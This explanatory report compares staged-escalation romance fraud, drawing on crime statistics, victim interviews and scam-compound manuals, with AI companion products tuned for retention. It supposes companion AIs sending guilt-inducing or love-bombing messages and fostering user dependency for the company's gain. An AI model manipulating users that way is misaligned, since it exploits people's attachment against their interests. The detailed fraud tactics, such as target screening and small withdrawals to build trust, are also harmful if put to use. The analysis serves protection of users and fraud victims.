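# Long-con romance fraud as a model for AI companion products tuned for engagement

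## Romance fraud, AI companions and the argument that links them

Romance fraud is the crime of obtaining money from someone by faking a romantic or close relationship, usually online. The fraudster often spends weeks or months building the relationship before mentioning money, so that the request seems to come from a partner or friend. AI companions are commercial chat products that people use as a partner, friend or confidant, and the companies that sell them generally earn more the longer users stay. The question linking the two subjects is whether a company that tunes its product to bring users back could lead some of them from trust to dependency to payment, as a fraudster does, without anyone having planned it.

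### Terms

The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the British banking trade body, describes the classic pattern. The fraudster sets up a fake profile, builds a relationship over time, then claims to have trouble with a visa, an illness or a flight and asks for help with the cost. Grooming is the phase in which the fraudster builds trust and attachment. "The ask" is the point at which the fraudster uses that attachment to get money.

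In romance-baiting, a fraudster posing as a romantic partner leads the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency, instead of asking for a gift or a loan. The victim sees invented profits on a website the fraudsters control and pays in more money. This is commonly called "pig butchering", after the practice of fattening a pig before slaughter. Many researchers, including Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, avoid that name because they consider it dehumanising.

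A companion product is an AI chat product that people buy or use as a friend, partner or confidant. This includes purpose-built apps such as Replika and Nomi, and general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them in this way. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. For six of them, the AI was a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok).

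Retention is the share of users who come back after a given time. If 1,000 people install an app and 300 still open it a month later, its one-month retention is 30%; the other 70% are its churn. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a product's behaviour by measures such as retention, conversation length and the number of messages sent. In the simplest case, a company shows two versions of a greeting to two groups of users and keeps the version that brings more people back the next day. A company can also train the language model itself using such a measure as the reward signal, which is the number that training pushes the model to increase. Makers of games and social networks have long tuned their products for retention, but the maker of a companion is tuning the behaviour of a character whom the user may treat as a person.

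A user's attachment to a product is easy to confuse with dependency on it. Attachment is an emotional bond that leads people to seek closeness and feel distress at separation, and it is an ordinary part of friendship and marriage. Dependency is continued seeking of a relationship or product out of proportion to the pleasure or benefit it brings. Psychologists distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" to repeat it, and Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, describe how dependency can arise when people go on wanting something they enjoy less and less.

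### How common each is

The main US counts of romance fraud come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and from an alert by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), the consumer-protection agency. The alert misprints the year's losses of $1.48 billion as $1.48 million. The agency's figure for losses in the first nine months alone, given in Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion*, was already over a billion dollars. British figures come from the banks and from the City of London Police's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply*.

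| Source | Reports or cases in 2025 | Losses in 2025 | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | 23,159 | $929.3 million | Complaints up 29%, losses up 38% |
| FTC | 55,604 (January to September) | $1.48 billion (full year) | Losses up 22% |
| UK Finance | 6,335 | £39.2 million | Cases up 22%, losses up 23% |
| City of London Police | 10,784 | More than £102 million | Reports up 29% |

The two British totals differ because the banks count only payments that their own customers authorised and that the banks then identified as fraud, while the police count what victims report. The police note that many romance frauds also involve a fake investment, and a bank may well record such a case as an investment scam instead. UK Finance put losses from investment scams at £221.5 million.

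The same difficulty affects the American figures, probably on a larger scale. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so a romance-baiting case can be recorded as investment fraud. Losses to cryptocurrency investment fraud were $7.2 billion in 2025, and the bureau lists dating apps among the places where these frauds begin, along with text messages, social media and advertisements. It is unclear how much of that sum followed a feigned relationship. The $929 million recorded for "confidence/romance" fraud therefore omits some losses to the long frauds at issue here, and it includes losses to frauds based on feigned family ties, such as the scam in which a caller poses as a grandchild in trouble.

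All of these are counts of reported fraud, and most victims never report. The FTC's *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which 4.8% of the victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Some victims do not yet know they have been defrauded. In 2025 an FBI operation contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% were unaware of the fraud.

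Losses are also very uneven, and a minority of ruinous cases accounts for much of the money. The FTC gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which must be a median, because its nine-month totals average nearly $21,000 per report. In Britain the average loss reported to the police was £9,500, and some people lost up to £1 million.

The most useful figures on AI companionship come from a survey of 2,028 British adults, a sample matched to the census, that Kirk and colleagues carried out before a trial. Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used AI designed for companionship. Research on dedicated companion apps therefore covers a small part of this use, though perhaps the most intense part.

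*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites two other surveys with higher numbers. In one, of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% were regular users. In the other, a global survey from June 2025, 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support. Differences in respondents' ages and in the wording of the questions probably explain much of the spread. The number of dedicated apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 337 by July 2025.

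These percentages are not directly comparable with the fraud figures. Police and banks count people who have lost money, whereas the surveys count people who have used a product, many of them without harm. No agency publishes an annual count of people harmed by companion products.

### The argument

The case for using romance fraud as a model can be put in five steps:

1. Long romance frauds work by staged escalation. The fraudster takes each step only once the last has succeeded, moves the victim from trust to dependency, and makes the costly request late.
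2. Tuning a chat product for retention can favour the same behaviours, such as constant attention, declarations of affection and reluctance to let the user go, because they bring people back.
3. Those behaviours make some users dependent on the product.
4. The company turns that dependency into something of value to itself (money, time or personal data) at the user's cost.
5. Research on fraud therefore helps to predict and prevent harm from companion products.

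The argument's opening claim is the best supported. UK Finance found an average of 9.7 payments per romance scam in 2025, the most of any of its eight scam types, and interprets this as a sign that criminals build trust over time and usually start with smaller amounts. Purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, averaged about 1.5. Gressel and colleagues found a similar emphasis on trust in one division of about 300 people at a romance-baiting compound in Myanmar, where 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust, while senior colleagues made the request for money.

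This makes the second step plausible. Friendly conversation is also a companion company's product, and the company has commercial reasons to find out which kinds keep people talking. Kirk and colleagues raise a further concern, which also applies to general assistants. Developers typically train models on people's approval of short, isolated exchanges, but people then use those models for months. A trait that pleases users in the first conversation may affect them differently by the fiftieth. Still, the claim is only that tuning *can* favour these behaviours. A company may measure retention and still reject changes that raise it by making users feel guilty about leaving.

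Experiments are needed to establish whether the behaviours cause dependency. Observing heavy users will not settle the question, because people who are already lonely or distressed may be the most drawn to a companion.

The fourth step depends heavily on the words "at the user's cost". Every subscription business makes money from customers who would be sorry to lose the service, and a user who gladly pays for something that does them good has lost nothing. To show a loss, a critic would have to point to users who pay, stay or disclose more than they would choose to on reflection, or who give up something better for the companion.

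Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that what fraud researchers know depends on features the two cases share. Some of it clearly does not. The City of London Police tell the public to watch for excuses for avoiding video calls or meetings in person, and never to send money to someone they have not met face to face. Both rules are meant to expose a false identity, so neither helps a user who knows there is no one to meet. The same list advises caution when someone expresses strong emotions early on, and suggests talking to a trusted friend or relative when something feels pressured. That advice makes as much sense for an AI companion as for a stranger on a dating site. The conclusion is therefore more likely to hold for knowledge about how the relationship develops than for knowledge about detecting a false identity.

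There are four main objections to the comparison:

- A romance fraudster lies on purpose, whereas a companion product can profess love without any human being intending to deceive the user.
- The fraud victim believes in a partner who does not exist, while most companion users know that they are talking to a machine.
- Many users benefit, for instance through relief from loneliness, and for them the company of the product is a service and not a lure.
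- The losses are far smaller: one of Chen and Hiniker's participants spoke of paying $40 and thought it worth the money, against the average of £9,500 that British victims of romance fraud reported.

Work on "dark patterns", interfaces that steer users against their own interests, partly answers the objection about intent. The definition that Rauh and colleagues adopt applies "regardless of designer intent", so a design can count as manipulative because of how it affects people, though that does not make it fraud. The objection about scale is stronger for money than for time or distress, which the fraud statistics do not measure for either romance fraud or AI companions.

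### Who has made the comparison

Few writers have directly linked romance fraud to AI companions, and those who have do not take the argument far. EndTAB, an organisation that works on technology-enabled abuse, likens companion apps' push notifications to love-bombing in its blog post *When Love-Bombing Is a Feature, Not a Red Flag*. Love-bombing means overwhelming someone with affection to control them. The post's examples include "Are you ignoring me? Did I do something wrong?", and it treats these messages as a deliberate way to raise engagement. However, it compares the apps to a manipulative partner and does not mention fraud or a sequence that ends in a request for money.

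Gressel and colleagues approach the link from the opposite direction. They study criminals who use language models to build trust with victims before defrauding them, so they test what the technology can do for a deceiver but don't cover cases without one.

Chen and Hiniker come closest to linking romance fraud and AI companions. They define "relationship-based deceptive patterns" as interface patterns that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. They look for ways to protect users by examining earlier services that made money from people's wish for love. One of their precedents is the UK's Online Fraud Charter of 2023, an agreement between the government and technology companies that explicitly covers romance fraud. They call it regulation, but it is voluntary. Its measures include warnings about risky messages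 from unknown accounts, quick reporting routes, rapid removal of fraudulent accounts, and fraud detection systems. Another precedent is the FTC's action against Match Group, a dating company that used "someone likes you" notices to induce people to return or subscribe. The resulting order restricted deceptive advertising and required clearer disclosures and simpler cancellation.

Of the two precedents, the Match case is closer to AI companions, because the company both sent the romantic lure and collected the subscription. Under the charter, a platform protects its users from criminals who come in from outside, and its interests need not conflict with the users' interests. A companion company supplies the partner itself, so a warning about a suspicious new contact would have to be a warning about its own product. Chen and Hiniker use both precedents as examples of how protections have developed,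 but do not compare the stages of a romance fraud with the course of a companion relationship.

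## Staged escalation in long romance frauds

Staged escalation, the pattern on which the comparison with companion products rests, has four marks:

- The steps follow a fixed order.
- The fraudster takes the next step only after the last one has succeeded. Someone who barely replies does not receive declarations of love, and someone who shows no attachment does not receive a request for money.
- After a refusal, the fraudster returns to an earlier step and tries again later.
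- The costly request comes late, when the target has already invested time and feeling.

Ordinary courtship shares some of this, since most people move gradually and wait for signs of interest before going further. The fraudster waits instead for a sign that the target is ready to pay. But all four marks concern behaviour, so an observer could in principle detect them without knowing what anybody intended, in a chat product as well as in a crime.

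### Whitty's seven stages

The most widely used account of the sequence comes from Whitty (2013), in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*. Whitty interviewed 20 people, all but one of them living in Britain, who had fallen for a fake partner online. Sixteen had lost money, in amounts from £300 to £240,000. The other four had paid nothing but still felt they were victims. The relationships had lasted between a couple of months and three years. From these accounts Whitty drew up a model with seven stages:

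1. The target is hoping to find an ideal partner. Some interviewees had been looking for years, while others had only recently left a relationship.
2. The fraudster presents a profile that fits this hope, using stolen photographs. The fake men were often widowed professionals or businessmen with a child, and the fake women were typically students or in low-paid work such as nursing.
3. Grooming begins. The fraudster claims to live abroad, which explains why the couple cannot meet and allows time for a bond to form through daily messages. Most people who meet on a dating site try to see each other within weeks. Towards the end of this stage, the fraudster may ask for a gift.
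4. In "the sting", the fraudster asks for money, either by starting with a small amount or by inventing a crisis such as a hospital bill.
5. More crises or small requests follow, until the victim runs out of money, leaves or learns of the fraud.
6. In a few cases, once the victim had no money left, the fraudster pressed for sexual acts in front of a webcam, and sometimes used the recording for blackmail.
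7. The fraudster returns with a new story. Some posed as West African police who could release the stolen money for a fee. Others confessed to the fraud but said that they had since fallen in love for real.

The request for a gift at the end of the third stage tests the target's readiness to pay at little risk to the fraudster. If the target agrees, the fraudster can go on to ask for money, and if the target declines, the relationship can continue much as before. Giving the gift may also make the target readier to pay. Salespeople have long used this effect, which psychologists call the foot-in-the-door technique. Someone who grants a small request becomes more likely to grant a larger one, out of a wish to be consistent.

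In Whitty's model, when a victim refuses a request at the fourth stage and tries to leave, the fraudster returns to grooming until the victim is ready to pay. Some fraudsters asked for less instead. One man, asked for about £2,000 towards an airfare, said he could not afford it. His supposed girlfriend replied that she could find half, and he sent the rest. Other fraudsters handled refusal badly. When one victim began asking questions about a story that had become too elaborate, the fraudster turned aggressive and accused him of not caring, and the victim left for good.

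Another interviewee's experience suggests how much a late request can matter. He broke off contact with one fraudster after two weeks, when the supposed partner claimed to need money on a business trip to Nigeria. During the interview, it became clear that a second fraudster, who claimed to live in Romania, was also deceiving him. This one had waited more than a year before asking for money, and the man believed the relationship was genuine. Whitty infers that people are more likely to be taken in by a fraudster who is more skilful at grooming. That is plausible, but this is a single case, and the two frauds differed in more than timing. Many people associate Nigeria with email fraud, so the destination alone may have made him suspicious.

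Fraudsters often start with a small request, but they don't need to. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had been in touch with a fraudster for about a month, and he had never asked her for anything. He had asked what she wanted from life, and when she said she hoped to live in France, he asked how much money she had. He proposed marriage and offered to put in the same amount. Then he announced a crisis, and she sent more than £90,000 in one weekend.

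### How scam compounds divide the work

In romance-baiting, criminal companies divide this work among many people. Gressel and colleagues describe three phases: Hook (finding and screening targets), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking the money). Their account draws on interviews with 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader or money launderer. They also identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. A single compound may house several companies, each with divisions that run particular scams.

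During the Hook phase, workers use bought identities to open social media accounts and contact large numbers of people. One survivor described having to find out each person's age, job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. Companies screen for people who have money and seem easy to influence, for instance because they are lonely, eager to connect and not very sceptical. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts.

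A company running a long romance fraud screens its targets because building trust takes weeks of labour, and it wants to use that labour where it expects the largest return. Screening also makes it harder to estimate how persuasive the later stages are, because by the time someone sees the fake investment site, the company has already removed many of the people who would have refused. A high success rate at that point would not mean that the same approach works on most people.

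In the Myanmar division mentioned earlier, 87% of staff did Hook and Line work. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker phase, management, money laundering and technical systems, so at most about one person in eight was involved in taking the money. The others worked from detailed playbooks and were threatened with violence if they missed their quotas. Companies also kept workers in debt by charging inflated prices for amenities, and one insider received a bill for "breathing seaside air".

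Once a worker has gained a victim's trust, company rules require a handover to senior staff for the Sinker phase. The new operator appears to the victim to be the same person. Insiders said this phase is short but decisive, and that a clumsy operator could waste weeks of grooming.

Scam compounds separate the person who creates the attachment from the person who exploits it. A trafficked worker may spend weeks being kind to a stranger without wanting the fraud to succeed or receiving much of the money. The people who run the compounds still intend to defraud the victim, so the comparison with companion products needs some care. The compounds are an example of trust-building by people whose own motives have little to do with the outcome, but not of fraud without a deceiver.

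### What the training manuals contain

Insiders' accounts depend on what people remember and are willing to tell, but training documents offer a separate source. In *Fake it till you make it*, Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026) obtained 42 manuals, mostly in Chinese, from Telegram channels that circulate them. They analysed 26, stopping when further manuals added nothing new. The manuals ranged from a few pages to more than 200. Throughout, the manuals' writers call victims "clients" and cryptocurrency platforms "products". Nearly all the manuals that cover the whole fraud instruct readers to collect the same five facts: age, occupation, marital status, home ownership and vehicles. This is good support for what insiders said about screening.

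Asyalı and colleagues listed the tactics in the manuals and compared them with 38 theories from psychology and communication studies, which they narrowed to seven. They use the industry's names for the stages (hunting, raising and killing), which roughly match Hook, Line and Sinker. The table gives the stage at which they found each theory used most fully.

| Theory | Central idea | Fullest use |
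|---|---|---|
| Impression management | People shape how others see them | Hunting |
| Social penetration | Closeness grows as people move from superficial to intimate disclosures | Hunting |
| Attachment | Bonds form with someone who is reliably available and responsive | Raising |
| Triangular theory of love | Love combines intimacy, passion and commitment | Raising |
| Interdependence | Commitment grows as partners' goals and investments become entwined | Raising |
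| Hierarchy of needs | People look for safety and belonging first, then for esteem and fulfilment | Killing |
| Self-determination | People are motivated by feeling free, capable and connected | Killing |

In this mapping, pacing and a change of theme before the money is taken help to explain the order of the fraud. The manuals' writers advise revealing personal matters gradually, and the researchers link this to evidence that becoming intimate too early makes people suspicious. The theme then changes: the researchers found full use of attachment theory during raising and none during killing, because by then the bond already exists. The fraudster now presents investing as the victim's own achievement and a step towards a shared future, and stresses that the decision is the victim's.

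In the older type of romance fraud, the scammer typically asks the victim to rescue someone from a crisis. A romance-baiting victim instead hears about an opportunity and may feel grateful for it, so the costly request may not feel like a cost at the time. Asyalı and colleagues consider this appeal to personal growth distinctive of romance-baiting.

The manuals are strong evidence that criminals teach this order deliberately, but weaker evidence for the seven theories. A few manuals refer directly to a theory, such as the hierarchy of needs, but the researchers made most of the matches themselves, and another team might have kept a different seven of the 38. A match also does not show that a tactic works for the reason the theory gives. The researchers relied largely on machine translation, with a native speaker checking key passages. They do not know when the manuals were written, and most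 of the documents concern Chinese victims.

### A composite case

The case below combines steps from the insiders' accounts, the manuals and the 2,570 victims' reports that Acharya and Holz (2024) examined in *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams*. Anna, Daniel and the sums are fictional.

Anna is 54 and divorced, and she manages a dental practice. A stranger called Daniel messages her on a social network, apparently by mistake, and they start chatting. Within a few days he knows what she does, that she owns her home and has savings, and that she replies quickly. If she had been short of money or slow to answer, he would probably have stopped writing. Daniel suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, which the social network's fraud checks do not cover.

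For six weeks Daniel writes to Anna every morning and evening. At first they discuss food and work. Later he tells her about a painful divorce, and she tells him about hers. They begin to imagine a house by the sea. Daniel occasionally mentions that he trades cryptocurrency, and in the seventh week he offers to teach her. Anna says no. He drops the subject, and for two weeks they go back to talking about their days and their plans. When he offers again, she agrees to try trading a small amount.

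By now a senior operator is writing Daniel's messages. Anna deposits $500 on a trading site that the fraudsters control. A few days later the site shows $650. She withdraws $150, and the money reaches her bank account. She then deposits $5,000, sees another gain and withdraws $1,000, which also arrives.

Daniel tells her about an opportunity that will close within days, and she puts in $40,000 from her retirement savings. The site soon shows a balance of $110,000. When she tries to withdraw $30,000, customer support tells her she must first deposit $9,000 to verify her identity. One victim in Acharya and Holz's data reported a similar demand. Anna pays because $9,000 seems small beside $110,000. Customer support then asks for another $6,000, which she borrows. After that payment, the site and Daniel disappear. Anna has made five payments totalling $60,500 and received $1,150, so she has lost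 $59,350.

Anna was cautious enough to test the site with a small sum, and her two early withdrawals gave her real money. This was more convincing than anything Daniel could have said about his honesty. It also cost the fraudsters nothing, because the $1,150 came out of the $5,500 she had already paid in. In Whitty's model, the fraudster learns about the victim by making a small request. Here, Anna also appears to have drawn a conclusion about the fraudster from her small deposit, and that conclusion was false.

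### How well the stage models hold up

Most of what researchers know about the sequence comes from interviewing victims afterwards. *Victim as a Service* (2025) contrasts such interviews with studies of indirect traces, such as cryptocurrency payments, which show nothing about the fraudsters' tactics or how they adapt. Hindsight can distort the interviews, because someone who knows that a relationship ended in theft may see every part of months of conversation as preparation. Victims also cannot observe why a fraudster moved to the next stage at a particular moment.

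Larger samples do not remove these difficulties. Of the 2,570 victims in Acharya and Holz's data, 1,427 described how the fraudster built the relationship. The other 1,143 may have had a different experience or not mentioned that part.

Repeated use of Whitty's model can also make the evidence for it look stronger than it is. *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 26 studies published up to 2021 and found that her model was the dominant framework. Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of them. A study that starts by assuming the model's seven stages does not independently confirm them. Fifteen of the studies focused on victims and eight on offenders, but only two, both from Ghana, engaged directly and in depth with people who commit romance fraud.

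Lazarus and colleagues also criticize the model for concentrating on the psychology of individual victims and leaving out the social conditions that support fraud. They add that it neglects earlier research, much of it by West African scholars, on advance-fee fraud, in which victims pay modest sums in the hope of receiving a much larger one. This second criticism is fair because the earlier research deserved credit, but it is not evidence against the sequence of stages. If similar stages appear in an older fraud that involved no romance, the pattern may be more general than Whitty's interviews could establish.

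*Love as Bait* (Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan, 2025) reviewed 50 studies, ten of which contained a model of the fraud process, including one with 16 steps. It used this material to build a crime script, which maps offenders' actions from preparation to aftermath. The script has nine scenes: preparation, choice of target, first contact, the move to a private channel, grooming, the sting, payment, "the squeeze" (such as blackmail) and the aftermath.

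Fraudsters can skip actions within a scene, combine them or return to an earlier scene. They revise the fake persona as they learn about the target, go back to grooming when they meet resistance, and sometimes select the same victim again after the fraud has ended. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan conclude that the process is not linear and list Whitty's model among those that assume it is linear. That is only partly fair, because Whitty's model includes the return to grooming, and they cite Whitty as their source for it. Their script also inherits some weaknesses from the studies behind it. None of the ten earlier models used information directly from offenders, and nobody has yet tested their script against court records or new interviews.

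Of the four marks, the fixed order has the weakest support. Fiona's fraudster went straight to a large request, and most of the victims who reached Whitty's seventh stage had skipped the sixth. There is better evidence for a looser rule, in which the fraudster builds some trust before the main request and chooses what to do next based on the victim's response. Evidence from insiders and training manuals supports this rule and doesn't depend on victims' memories. The rule also suits fraudsters better, because they would lose every victim who refused once if they couldn't return to grooming. Anyone looking for staged escalation in a companion product should therefore check whether its behaviour changes with the user's response, and need not expect seven stages in order.

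The evidence also supports the claim that the request comes late, if "late" refers to how far the relationship has developed. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan found that most romance frauds last several months, but some end within days and a few have lasted as long as eight years. Fiona had known her fraudster for only a month when the request came, but she was already planning to marry him.

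## Trust, dependency and harm in fraud victims

When Fiona sent her savings to a man she had known for a month, she believed his story, relied on him and loved him. These are different states. A story is credible if it seems true. Trust is a willingness to rely on someone, for example by lending them money when repayment depends only on their goodwill. Attachment and dependency, as defined earlier, concern the relationship itself, and people can be attached to someone they do not trust.

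### From belief to dependency

In the accounts that Whitty collected, belief usually came first. Pam's supposed boyfriend said he was leaving the air force and named a base she knew, so his story seemed "very feasible". Ann began to trust her fraudster with money after he sent a huge box of flowers, with chocolates and a teddy bear, which led a sceptical friend to concede that he was genuine. Elizabeth became attached in less than two weeks to a man who seemed to understand what she kept hidden. Judy described becoming dependent on her fraudster. She talked to him online for two hours every night and came to "live for that email" in the morning. This sequence is a reconstruction, since each woman's account illustrates only one step.

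Dependency and harm can continue after trust has ended. Whitty and Buchanan (2015), in *The Online dating romance scam*, used the same 20 interviews to study the fraud's psychological effects. A man they call Paul was angry when he learned the truth, but still missed the invented person. Two interviewees said they would pay to continue a relationship they knew was false. One was a heterosexual man, and the police had already told him that he was writing to a male criminal.

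Victims can also trust a fraudster enough to send money before they fully believe him. In *Inside Romance Frauds*, Carter analyses the messages between a fraudster and a woman she calls Mandy, who lost £60,000 in six months. Mandy told him "I'm taking a huge risk" but still agreed to send £50,000, which she described as everything she had.

Paul's case is relevant to AI companions because he remained attached after he stopped believing his partner was real. But he became attached while he still believed it, so his case does not show whether people become attached in the same way to a partner they have always known is artificial. Only research on companion users can answer that question.

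### How the bond forms

Whitty explains the attachment partly through Joseph Walther's theory of "hyperpersonal" relationships, in which people who communicate online become closer than they would face to face. The sender chooses what to reveal and can plan each message. The receiver takes the messages as evidence of similarity and good character, and builds an idealised picture of the sender. They give the conversation most of their attention because the outside world is filtered out. Written messages also last, and victims reported continually rereading their emails.

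Under this theory, two people can idealise each other by email even if both are honest. Meeting gives them a chance to correct their impressions, which a romance fraudster prevents by never meeting the victim.

Closeness also grew through self-disclosure. In most friendships, people confide in each other about equally. *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (Whitty, 2015) draws on 200 posts from a support site, the same 20 interviews, and a conversation with an investigator at what was then Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency. The exchange had seemed mutual to the victims, but on reflection they often realised that they had disclosed more than the fraudster. Some had shared things they had never told anyone else. Many called the relationship therapeutic. Harvey, one of the interviewees, said that it had given him a more positive outlook and that he did not much mind losing the money.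 Feeling better because of a relationship is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

Whitty argues that once the daily messages became routine, they strengthened the bond and made the relationship harder to leave. Routine also makes an absence noticeable. When Judy's fraudster missed a message, she worried about him, and she felt relief when the next one came. The relief may have reinforced the habit, since the person who caused the worry was the only one who could end it. Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards (2018), in *Understanding Romance Fraud*, interviewed 21 Australian victims, one of whom feared an abduction when the supposed partner disappeared for two weeks.

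Isolation from friends removes people who might challenge the story and leaves the victim with fewer people to fall back on. One of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees broke with a close friend who lived nearby and had said the relationship was a fraud. When the friend proved right, the woman was too ashamed to tell her, and so lost her support as well. Fraudsters often encourage secrecy, but victims can also withdraw without being asked, as with Judy, whose children were used to seeing her "buried in the computer".

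### Why victims go on paying

The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because one has already invested in it. Whitty found it among romance fraud victims, although most were hoping more to secure the relationship than to recover their money. In AlphaGalileo's *It's grooming, not gullibility*, the forensic linguist Nicci MacLeod describes how fraudsters present "one final payment" as the last obstacle to happiness, then always follow it with another.

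Sunk costs make leaving feel like a waste, and near wins add to this by making staying seem worthwhile. A near win is a failure that comes close to success, such as three lemons and an orange on a slot machine. Researchers have used near wins to explain why some gamblers keep playing. In a romance fraud, the victim might buy the partner a plane ticket, then hear that he or she had an accident on the way to the airport. Pam dressed up, paid £50 for a taxi and went to meet a flight, expecting to go on to a cocktail party with a man who never arrived. Whitty suggests that each new profile can also act as a near win for repeat victims, because the next partner might be real. The near-win explanation is a plausible reading of the interviews, but Whitty did not test whether victims with more near wins stayed longer.

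Many victims also looked for evidence, asking for boarding passes and following the news from the country where the partner claimed to be. One woman, whose partner claimed to be an American general, noticed that his flight from Iraq to Amsterdam was with a Nigerian airline. This reminded her of Nigerian email fraud, so she asked him about it. He replied that a Nigerian ambassador was involved in his work, and this persuaded her. Most interviewees had at some point heard from a friend or relative that they were being deceived, but had dismissed the warning.

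Whitty explains this through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. People can reduce it by giving up one belief or finding a reason to discount the other. Someone in love finds it much easier to discount a strange choice of airline than to give up the partner. Believing the scammer's story helps a victim become attached, and the attachment then makes the story harder to doubt.

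### Addiction-like signs and life after discovery

Some of Whitty's interviewees said they felt addicted, and she recognised five symptoms in their accounts:

- The relationship became the most important thing in their lives (salience).
- They needed more communication over time (tolerance).
- They suffered when the fraudster stopped writing (withdrawal).
- They could not control their involvement.
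- They gave up social or leisure activities.

Whitty notes that researchers dispute the concept of addiction, and she does not say how many interviewees had each symptom. People in a happy new relationship may also show several of these symptoms. The change in how victims felt is better evidence of dependency. They recalled euphoria at first and then growing stress and anxiety, yet many kept trying to regain the early feeling. Pursuing something after it has become mostly unpleasant fits the definition of dependency better than spending a lot of time on it does.

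Whitty found that most victims whom the police had informed of the fraud returned to it or fell for a new one. Vera was still talking to her fraudster after SOCA had told her he was a fraudster and asked her to stop. She first said she wanted her money back, then that she wanted to catch him. When asked whether she found it hard to break off contact, she said yes, that she cared about him and would be alone again. In later interviews, she believed that he loved her, and she planned to send him more money.

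Most of Whitty and Buchanan's interviewees struggled to separate the criminal from the character. Rose had seen pictures of scammers and knew that one had written the emails, but she still imagined them coming from the man whose photographs the scammer had used. Lucy could not imagine a criminal being so kind. They had accepted that a criminal wrote to them but kept their image of the character, which may be why a correct explanation had so little effect.

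Repeat victimisation is not always a sign of dependency. One man had fallen for more than 40 romance frauds, but criminals sell one another lists of previous victims, so someone on a list will meet more fraudsters than other people do, however they feel about the last one.

### Errors of judgement or psychological abuse

Whitty's account of persuasion builds on earlier work by Lea, Fischer and Evans, who argued that people fall for scams because they make errors in decision-making, such as trusting authority figures or rushing because an offer is about to expire. Carter, as well as Cross and colleagues, instead start from what the fraudster does to the victim and compare it with psychological abuse in domestic violence.

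Cross and colleagues searched their interviews with 21 victims, who had each lost at least A$10,000, for nine types of psychological abuse identified in research on domestic violence. *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break the hearts and wallets*, their article in The Conversation, reports that 16 of the victims, 12 women and four men, described eight of the nine types between them. Some fraudsters demanded to know what the victim was doing online when not talking to them. Others shouted insults or threw tantrums when the money did not come. Some went silent for a week and, when the victim voiced doubts, asked "Don't you trust me?"

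Carter (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* from the messages in one case, Mandy's. The fraudster, "Avery", posed as a boxing promoter. He first told her that his business needed large investments and often lost money before it made any. Nine days later he asked for £6,000 to clear goods at a port within 48 hours. He wrote that the problem had made him sick, and he called himself her husband. The urgent request for money fitted what he had already told Mandy about his work.

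After sending the £6,000, Mandy told her family and friends, who were horrified. She wrote to Avery that he would not get another penny. Two minutes later he replied that friends are jealous and that listening to them would leave her "lonely forever". Within two days he was calling himself the only man who loved her.

The abuse account explains cases that are hard to describe as errors. Mandy knew about the risk and asked people she trusted, which is what good judgement requires, and Avery responded by attacking her trust in them. Some victims paid out of fear or guilt, with little hope of a reward. An error of judgement should end once the person has the right information, but Vera had it and stayed. In UK Finance's *Romance frauds reality building better protections*, Carter argues that by the time the request comes, a groomed victim is unlikely to recognise it as criminal.

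The evidence for the abuse account is still thin. Carter studied one relationship in depth. Cross and colleagues used interviews from a larger project that had not asked about psychological abuse, so the other five victims may have experienced it without mentioning it. But a list of nine broad types of abuse will match something in many unhappy relationships. A romance fraudster in another country also lacks the threat of physical violence that keeps many people in abusive homes.

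The two accounts can be combined, since an abuser may make a victim's errors more likely. They differ most over blame. In *Online romance scams and victimhood*, Sorell and Whitty ask whether victims share responsibility for their losses, particularly those who pay after an official warning. As Lazarus and colleagues summarise the argument, victims are more responsible the more contrary evidence they ignore, but grooming or addiction may stop them from recognising that evidence as a sign of fraud. If so, a victim's apparent carelessness late in a fraud is weak evidence of how careful they were at the start.

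### Who is at risk

Researchers have had little success in predicting who will become a victim. The most informative study is Buchanan and Whitty's 2013 survey, *The online dating romance scam*. They expected victims to be lonelier, more extraverted, more agreeable, less neurotic, more romantic and more sensation-seeking than other online daters. Their first sample was 853 users of a dating company's websites, including 137 whom a fraudster had fooled. Their second was 397 visitors to a victim support site, most of whom had been fooled.

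In both samples, only romantic beliefs predicted who had been fooled, and the important component of those beliefs was idealisation. The survey measured idealisation with three statements, such as that the relationship with one's true love will be nearly perfect. Loneliness did not predict victimhood after controlling for the other traits.

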